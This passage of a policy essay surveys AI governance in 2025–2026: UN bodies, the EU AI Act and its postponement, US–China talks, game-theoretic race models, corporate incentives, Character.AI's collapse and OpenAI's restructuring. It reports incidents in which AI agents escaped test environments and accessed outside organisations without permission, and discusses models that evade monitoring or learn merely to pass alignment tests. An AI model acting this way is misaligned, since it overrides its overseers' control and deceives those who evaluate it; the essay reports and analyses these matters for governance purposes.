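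In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two new AI bodies. Brookings had advised against this kind of step in 2024, concluding from GPAI's experience that the UN should use an existing organisation with a good record rather than build a new one. The 40 members of the first body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, are to summarise research on non-military AI every year. The Assembly scheduled meetings of the second, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue's agenda is broad enough for both camps, since it includes safe AI systems, human rights, and the lack of AI expertise in poorer countries.

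The UN panel has a wider membership and a firmer legal basis than the Safety Report, which started two years earlier and covers a narrower subject. Both are too new to compare with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has worked since 1988. If governments come to treat either one as the standard account of the evidence, its choice of subjects will matter a great deal.

### The EU AI Act

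The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most ambitious attempt to address both camps' concerns in a single law. The first draft covered uses of AI that presentists worry about, such as hiring and policing, but not general-purpose models. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that legislators added these models because generative AI was spreading rapidly.

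The Act's duties for high-risk uses depend on the task the AI performs. A company that sells software for choosing job applicants, for example, must examine its training data for bias, keep records, and make sure that people can oversee the system. Some organisations that use such software must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. The duties for general-purpose models depend instead on the models' capabilities. Companies that develop the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", whatever their customers use the models for.

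The Act defines systemic risk broadly. *Recital 110*, part of its explanatory preamble, lists models that copy themselves or interfere with critical infrastructure alongside harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category, so its practical content depends on whoever applies it. So far, futurist concerns have had priority. The EU's Code of Practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed as a way of complying with the Act, requires them to always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Discrimination is not one of the four, although signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

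Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a leading general-purpose model already has to examine whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. A company that uses the model to build and sell a tool for ranking job applicants will not have to meet the Act's requirements on biased data until December 2027, because the EU amended the Act in 2026.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It delayed them by 16 months for AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the later date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

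| Part of the Act | Example | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Scoring people on their social behaviour | Since February 2025 |
| Bans added by the Omnibus | Apps that make fake nude images of real people | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency | Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | Since 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Assessing systemic risks | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
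| High-risk uses | Software that ranks job applicants | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | AI in a medical device | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay to administrative failures. The technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. These are real difficulties, but the delay means that the people the rules were meant to protect go without that protection for longer. The Omnibus also relaxed employers' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and employers now only have to support their learning.

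Presentists did gain something from the Omnibus. Besides banning fake nude images, it lets more organisations use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. An employer usually needs to know applicants' ethnicity to discover that a tool rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, but European privacy law restricts the use of such data. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends it, with the same safeguards, to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI.

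The delay did not affect the rules on general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the Omnibus was still being negotiated. Since August, the EU has therefore been able to enforce most of what futurists wanted from the Act, but presentists are still waiting for its central protections against discrimination.

### The first inquiries

The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, require a company to reduce a risk, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It says it prefers to start with informal talks with companies and to use these powers when talks are not enough.

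The AI Office used these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI). Companies with the riskiest models received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. One office was thus asking both whether companies could secure their models and whether they had respected artists' and writers' rights. AI ethics researchers had complained in 2023 that companies were not respecting those rights.

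The most important inquiries concern two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during tests and gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

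The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open them that month or in January, and a spokesperson's reply that it was still assessing the companies' answers.

The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, and both escapes happened during testing, so some lawyers think it does not apply. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU has strong powers over models that companies sell but weak powers over models still being tested, the stage at which many futurists expect the greatest danger.

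Staffing is another limit. In July the AI Office had 145 people, 38 of them working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for early use of the powers, wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This need not take staff away from discrimination cases, because national authorities will supervise most high-risk uses. But that division of work makes protection against discrimination depend on authorities in 27 countries, and delays in setting up national systems were one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk uses.

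### Has policy split in the same way as research?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations in 6,442 conference papers stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. They add that policy frameworks increasingly show the same division, but their data cover co-authorship, so that claim needs other evidence.

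One way to test whether AI policy has split between the near-term and long-term communities is to compare the International AI Safety Report with the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. If the split is complete, each document should cover one community's subjects and ignore the other's.

| Subject | International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 |
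|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | No section of its own | A main principle, and a policy area on gender |
| Jobs | A section on labour markets | A policy area on the economy and labour |
| Deception | Sections on criminal use of AI-generated content and on manipulation | A policy area on communication and information |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Sections on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical risks | A general principle of safety and security |
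| Human control | A section on AI that escapes control | A principle that people remain responsible and keep life-and-death decisions |
| Environment and culture | No section on either | A policy area for each |

The documents overlap on jobs, deception and human control. On control, UNESCO's members worried about people handing decisions to machines, while Bengio's group also worries about machines that resist being stopped. The clearest division is over discrimination. The first edition of the Safety Report, in 2025, had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the second concentrates on risks from the most advanced capabilities and no longer covers those subjects separately. On this evidence, the policy split is partial but widened between 2025 and 2026.

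The comparison is limited because UNESCO's members wrote their text before ChatGPT's release and made recommendations to governments, while the Safety Report only reviews evidence. Neither document represents policy as a whole. The AI Act is a counterexample, since legislators put both sets of concerns into one law.

The Act's advisers also come from both sides, and their leaders have more contact with each other than most researchers in the two communities do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on bridging near-term and long-term concerns, chairs the Scientific Panel, which advises on general-purpose models. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, co-chairs the Advisory Forum. Uuk reports that the leaders of both bodies met in November to discuss how they could work together.

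### Survival by changing purpose

None of the AI bodies discussed here that governments have founded since 2020 has closed, so Baum was right that institutions persist, at least for a few years. But his argument also requires an institution to keep working on what a camp cares about, because otherwise it doesn't help that camp. GPAI dropped its ambition to be an IPCC for AI, the British institute stopped working on bias, and safety is no longer the main theme of the summits.

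How easily an institution changes depends on who has to agree. The Security Council's membership has proved hard to change because all five permanent members would have to ratify an amendment. A British minister could rename the AI Safety Institute and change its priorities without a vote in Parliament, and the host of each AI summit chooses its theme. The AI Act is harder to change than either because the European Parliament and the member states must both agree, but they amended it less than two years after it came into force. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems without repealing them, and those duties will apply from December 2027 unless legislators act again. A legal duty is therefore a better way to keep an institution working on a particular concern until 2035 than a statement in a press release.

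Lasting institutions have so far helped futurists more than presentists. The AI Act is the best example of what Baum had in mind. It began with present harms, and it gave the EU an office that now asks AI companies how they contain their models. There is less sign that institutions founded because of advanced AI have helped presentists. Those that governments set up, such as the British institute and the Safety Report, included bias at first but later set it aside. Governments found it easier to agree on security risks, which also appealed to politicians who cared little for either camp.

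Britain has since proposed another agreement. In a speech the Prime Minister's Office published in November 2026 as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

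Presentists could support all four parts, provided that "incidents" includes discrimination as well as escaped agents. But the G20's presidency rotates each year, and its declarations do not bind its members. Unless governments write the compact into national law or assign a permanent body to check compliance, the next host could shift the agenda, as happened after the Bletchley summit.

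## Collective action among AI developers and governments

Safety tests take time, and a company or country that runs them may fall behind one that doesn't. Baum treated this as a collective action problem. It can arise with ordinary chatbots as well as with AGI, so presentists and futurists both have reason to want it solved.

### Care against speed

Suppose two developers are about to release competing products. Each can be careful and finish its safety tests, or be fast and skip them. The payoffs below are invented, and Developer A's comes first in each cell.

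| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by being fast, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful and 2 instead of 1 if B is fast. B faces the same choice, so both skip the tests and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by finishing them. This can happen even if neither is reckless or badly informed.

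A regulator can change the result by fining developers that skip tests. If the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, is F, a lone fast developer gets 4 − F and two fast developers get 2 − F each. Being careful is then better whatever the other developer does, as long as F is above 1. A fine of 4 works only if the regulator detects more than 25 per cent of skipped tests, while a fine of 10 works if it detects more than 10 per cent. The developers should welcome such a fine, because both would then be careful, get 3 and pay nothing. Where the law caps fines, as the EU's does at 3 per cent of turnover for general-purpose models, a developer can gain more from speed than it would lose to the maximum fine, even if detection is certain.

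Now suppose the product is a chatbot, and the tests check how it answers a 13-year-old who mentions self-harm. If only one developer skips them, it reaches the market months earlier and wins users. If both skip them, neither gains a lead, children come to harm, and both companies face lawsuits. The product could also be a far more capable model, with tests that check whether it pursues aims of its own when it seems to be unobserved. If only one developer skips these tests, it wins customers and investors. If both do, they risk losing control of their models and neither gains an advantage.

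A court can make a company pay after its chatbot has harmed a child, but the damage from a catastrophe might exceed everything the company owns. A fine for skipping the tests suits both cases, because the regulator can impose it before anyone is hurt.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

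A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε then raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival that would otherwise have succeeded is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

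Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

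Having more teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

Less intuitively, teams are never safer than when they know nothing about anyone's capability. A leader who knows that a rival is close cuts precautions to stay ahead. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. But if enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

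These percentages are not forecasts, because the teams in the model race once, without a regulator, and all know exactly how dangerous a shortcut is. Real developers disagree about the danger, and those who see the least may well be the fastest. Armstrong and colleagues' practical advice is more robust than the percentages. They suggest merging teams, sharing technology and building trust between countries, but admit that secrecy, which often makes the race safer, also makes trust harder to build.

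### Regulation and treaties

Baum's three possible solutions are government regulation, private ownership, and self-organisation by the people involved. He took them from the 1990 book *Governing the Commons* by Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries and forests.

The most ambitious form of regulation would be a world authority that could monitor AI projects and stop dangerous ones by force. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum granted that this might work in theory, but he thought it could allow abuse as severe as totalitarianism and was very unlikely because countries guard their sovereignty. He also doubted that a modest treaty was achievable, so he expected governments to play a partial role at most.

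A single government can act forcefully at home. In June 2026, the US government made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). But a country that stops only its own companies puts them in the position of the careful developer who gets a payoff of 1.

An international agreement would avoid that if each side could check that the other was complying. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that it is possible to constrain the development of the most advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, the main obstacle is getting rivals to sign.

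The US and Chinese presidents discussed AI guardrails in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported for Fortune that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, while Donald Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After a summit in Washington that month, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued its new working groups.

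The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, without giving a specific definition. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. The US Treasury Secretary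 said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

A hotline is worth having because it could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But neither government has publicly promised to go more slowly or to penalise a company that skips its tests, so the incentives haven't changed. Baum's low expectations of treaties have been about right so far.

### Chips as a lever

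A private owner of a natural resource has a reason to preserve it and can charge others for using it. Baum thought private ownership would do little for AI software, because access to software is hard to restrict, but saw more promise in hardware. Chip factories are large, visible and fixed in place, and the companies that run them tend to last for decades. In principle, a manufacturer could refuse to supply developers that cut corners on safety, but Baum doubted that manufacturers had enough reason to, since most of the benefit of safer AI would go to others.

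In practice, governments have restricted the supply of AI chips more than manufacturers have. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By September 2026, even the chips it had licensed for sale were not selling, according to Stan, and it tightened the restrictions just before the Shenzhen summit. That November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) urged the United States to keep these controls in place while seeking safety cooperation with China.

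Export controls slow a rival without requiring anyone to be careful. In the race model, they could lower risk by reducing the number of capable teams, but raise it by increasing enmity. Suppose they cut the number of teams from five to two and raised enmity from 0.5 to 1. The risk in the table would fall only from 45 to 42 per cent if all the teams knew one another's capabilities, and from 44 to 33 per cent if each team knew only its own.

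Better training methods may also make training compute less useful as a basis for regulation. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. A rule that applied only to larger training runs would not have covered these models.

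### Self-organisation

Baum considered self-organisation less elegant in theory than regulation or ownership but often successful in practice. His main example was the Partnership on AI, which brought technology companies together with groups such as Amnesty International to promote ethical principles. He was encouraged that Baidu had joined in 2018 as its first Chinese member. Baidu left in June 2020, within weeks of his paper's publication. That October the digital rights group Access Now resigned too, saying it had not seen the partnership change its member companies' attitudes.

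Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a narrower body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. This is useful, but all six companies are American, and the forum cannot punish a member. Ostrom found that lasting groups usually monitor their members and penalise those who break the rules.

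Without a regulator to impose fines, the threat of retaliation can deter developers from cheating. Suppose the two developers in the game play it repeatedly, and each is careful until the other is fast, then is fast in every later round. A developer that cheats gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so neither gains by cheating as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. Companies release new chatbots every few months, so this arrangement is plausible for child safety. It is less plausible for AGI, because a developer that expects the first AGI to decide the contest does not expect later rounds in which the other could retaliate.

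Amodei relies on a different mechanism, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in those practices. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

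In the game, competition for staff might reduce a lone fast developer's payoff by 1.5, to 2.5. If both developers were fast, neither would lose anything, because recruits would have no careful company to prefer. Each developer then does best by matching its rival, whether that rival is careful or fast. A good reputation can therefore keep an industry careful more easily than it can slow down one that is already racing.

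Governments can also push companies to organise themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Making it binding would add a penalty, which the voluntary version lacks.

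### Promises to pause

Several companies have promised to stop competing or developing models under certain conditions. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and in late 2026 it was still competing with the other leading companies. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training more capable models if its safety measures did not keep up. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below limits they had set.

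The leading companies have since qualified these promises, largely by making them depend on what rivals do. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its use of its safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise in February 2026. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if it both believed it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

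A developer's promise to be careful as long as its rivals are can still be useful. If two developers each make this promise and can see what the other does, both can safely keep it. If they can't see what the other does, each may assume the other is not being careful and stop being careful too. Anthropic's condition also fits the race model, in which only a team with a clear lead can take full precautions. But in a close race, every company can say that it is not the leader.

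By autumn 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were committing to slower AI development, as the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. Anthropic's Dario Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. He wants laws to pace development and set a speed limit that prevents AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

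Anthropic has begun to keep a recent promise to work with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says these evaluators will verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of research that AI carries out.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more exact form of pacing on 22 November. It uses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training and falls as models improve. Each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures but warned that loss has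 drawbacks as a basis for limits. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore respect a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

Both companies published their loss curves, including results for models they had not released. Anyone enforcing a common limit needs such figures, but in the race model they can also tempt a leader to cut corners. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) still gives METR's main conclusions. Letting evaluators see everything but publish only their conclusions may be the best compromise, provided that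 rivals trust the evaluators.

Pacing of this kind mainly serves futurists. A limit on loss would not make anyone test a chatbot for its effects on children.

### Whether talk of a race causes one

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in a 2018 paper that calling AI development a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. They said the label can make each side feel insecure, discourage cooperation and make safety work look like a delay. In 2019 Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, argued that "arms race" was the wrong description because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon in itself.

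One reply is that the race is real and people must be able to discuss it. Edward Geist, a policy researcher, wrote in 2016 that it was already too late to stop an AI arms race and that countries should manage it instead. The original game supports his view, because each developer does better by moving fast, whatever the other does. Changing the vocabulary would not change the payoffs, and might make the need for a penalty harder to see.

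The critics have a better case where reputation matters. In the version in which a lone fast developer gets 2.5, a developer does best to be careful if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. If it became convinced that its rival was racing, it would race as well. Nobody seems to have measured how much public talk shifts such beliefs, but American leaders have given Chinese developers plenty of reason to expect American companies to hurry. Berkowitz notes that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, and Amodei has warned against letting authoritarian states build AI first.

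## Corporate AI development

Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* describes an AGI profit–R&D synergy, in which each step towards AGI sells well enough that customers fund the research. Under these conditions, a company may hurry towards AGI even if it has no rival to fear. Without the synergy, someone has to fund years of research out of ambition or public spirit, and can stop if the work starts to look dangerous.

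Synergy also gives a company more reason to resist regulation. Suppose it spends $2 billion training a model that is a step towards AGI, then sells access for $500 million a month until a better model replaces it after eight months. It makes a profit of $2 billion on sales of $4 billion. Now suppose a regulator requires three months of safety tests before release, and the replacement still arrives on the same date. Sales fall to $2.5 billion, and profit falls by three-quarters to $0.5 billion. A laboratory with nothing to sell would lose three months but no income. The company would lose the same amount whether the tests check how the model talks to teenagers or whether it deceives its developers.

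Baum left open whether synergy would occur, because that depends on technical details of how AI develops into AGI. He thought synergy could make AGI much harder to govern.

### What the companies earn

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached a yearly rate of $100 billion by July 2026. In October, Anthropic published its accounts in its S-1, the prospectus that American companies file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the loss to an accounting rule. Because Anthropic's stock had risen, the company had to revalue notes that were in effect already shares. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion, and it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

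The doubts about profitability concern the future more than the present. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its computing costs, but puts its spending commitments at about $800 billion. That is eight years of the two companies' combined revenue at the July rate. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to recover. If growth does not recover, the commitments could ruin the company. OpenAI will probably not go public until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet check its profits in the same way.

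These companies sell the kind of model they use for their own research, which is stronger evidence of synergy than revenue alone. A company could earn revenue from products that do not lead toward AGI. Infobae reported in October that, according to the prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI reported in November that, of the research tasks given to its agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent without help. OpenAI also had 1.2 billion weekly users in September, so a better model can serve both its researchers and its customers.

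Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The process that futurists fear most would then be part of Anthropic's case to investors. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, criticised Anthropic for spending heavily on this research, and for its chip team and its deals for computing power. Dario Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call to pace AI development, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If speeding up AI research is ordinary business for an AI company, then Baum's synergy exists.

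However, the share of coding or research that AI does is not a measure of how much progress it causes. Anthropic based the 26 per cent figure on ratings by its own models. METR examined private evidence at Anthropic and found that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that strong AGI will take decades and cannot be developed in a laboratory alone, much of this revenue comes from useful software that is only a small step towards AGI.

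### Character.AI and Anthropic

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. Its founders, two former Google engineers, set out to build what the company called "personalized superintelligence" and intended the characters as a product on the way to that goal. In August 2024 Google hired the founders back, and Character.AI largely stopped training its own models from scratch, so its sales did not sustain the research.

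In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its characters. Other families sued too, and in November 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations. Futurism reported that Character.AI, which investors had once valued at over $1 billion, declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Creditors could now sell users' private conversations, and TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general objected. In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, subject to a court's approval. Character.AI says user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

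Anthropic's case involves no comparable injury. In August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a guide for security specialists. Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months no one had noticed a gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. The gap affected its protection against known chemical and biological weapons.

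In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's "low" risk rating. Their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the report's public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

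This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. All developers share part of the difficulty. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that a company's training may only teach a model to do well on alignment tests.

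METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because their capabilities were limited. This should worry futurists, because Anthropic earns more by making its models more capable, and every gain in capability weakens that reason for thinking them safe. Character.AI also had a commercial reason to put its product ahead of its precautions, since its service was valuable because of the time teenagers spent with its characters. A presentist concerned about cases like the 14-year-old's and a futurist concerned about more capable models could therefore both ask for independent tests before release.

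Neither case proves that money caused weak precautions. METR did not investigate Anthropic's motives, and Amodei can point to safety measures that cost the company income, such as using strict biological filters, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after the recent incidents. A company with $131 billion can afford such choices more easily than one running out of money.

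### The dispute over OpenAI's non-profit

A company's legal form can also limit the influence of profit. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and from 2019 it raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 its board proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Under this proposal, the non-profit would have lost control of the subsidiary. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because they enforce the law on charitable assets.

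Two groups of critics wrote to these officials. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 Californian charities, foundations and labour groups, wanted the charity's assets valued fairly and put to public use by a body independent of the company. A large enough payment might have met much of this demand. Former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter called *Not For Private Gain* in April 2025. They wanted the non-profit to keep control of AGI, and thought no payment could make up for losing it.

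In September 2025, after deaths that families linked to chatbots, the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about children's safety and mentioned their review of its restructuring in the same letter. They allowed a revised plan to go ahead that October.

| Who | What they wanted | What the attorneys general accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Charities and labour groups | A fair price for the charity's assets, under independent control | A stake of about 26 per cent for the non-profit, worth about $130 billion, but no independent charity |
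| Former staff and AI safety advocates | Continued non-profit control | The non-profit appoints and removes the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a model's release |
| The attorneys general | Better protection for children | A commitment to keep reducing risks to teenagers |

The company's directors must now consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security. This is an improvement over the first plan, but a fragile one, because the board that is supposed to restrain the company has almost the same members as the board that runs it.

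The critics mostly campaigned in parallel, with some joint work. The Midas Project, an AI safety watchdog, published *The OpenAI Files* in June 2025 with the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. OpenAI treated its critics as possible allies of Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing it and ran a competitor. It subpoenaed at least seven non-profits, including the San Francisco Foundation, which helped lead the charities' coalition, and the Future of Life Institute. The two campaigns defended the same safeguard for different reasons, much as Stix and Maas had recommended, although neither got everything it wanted.

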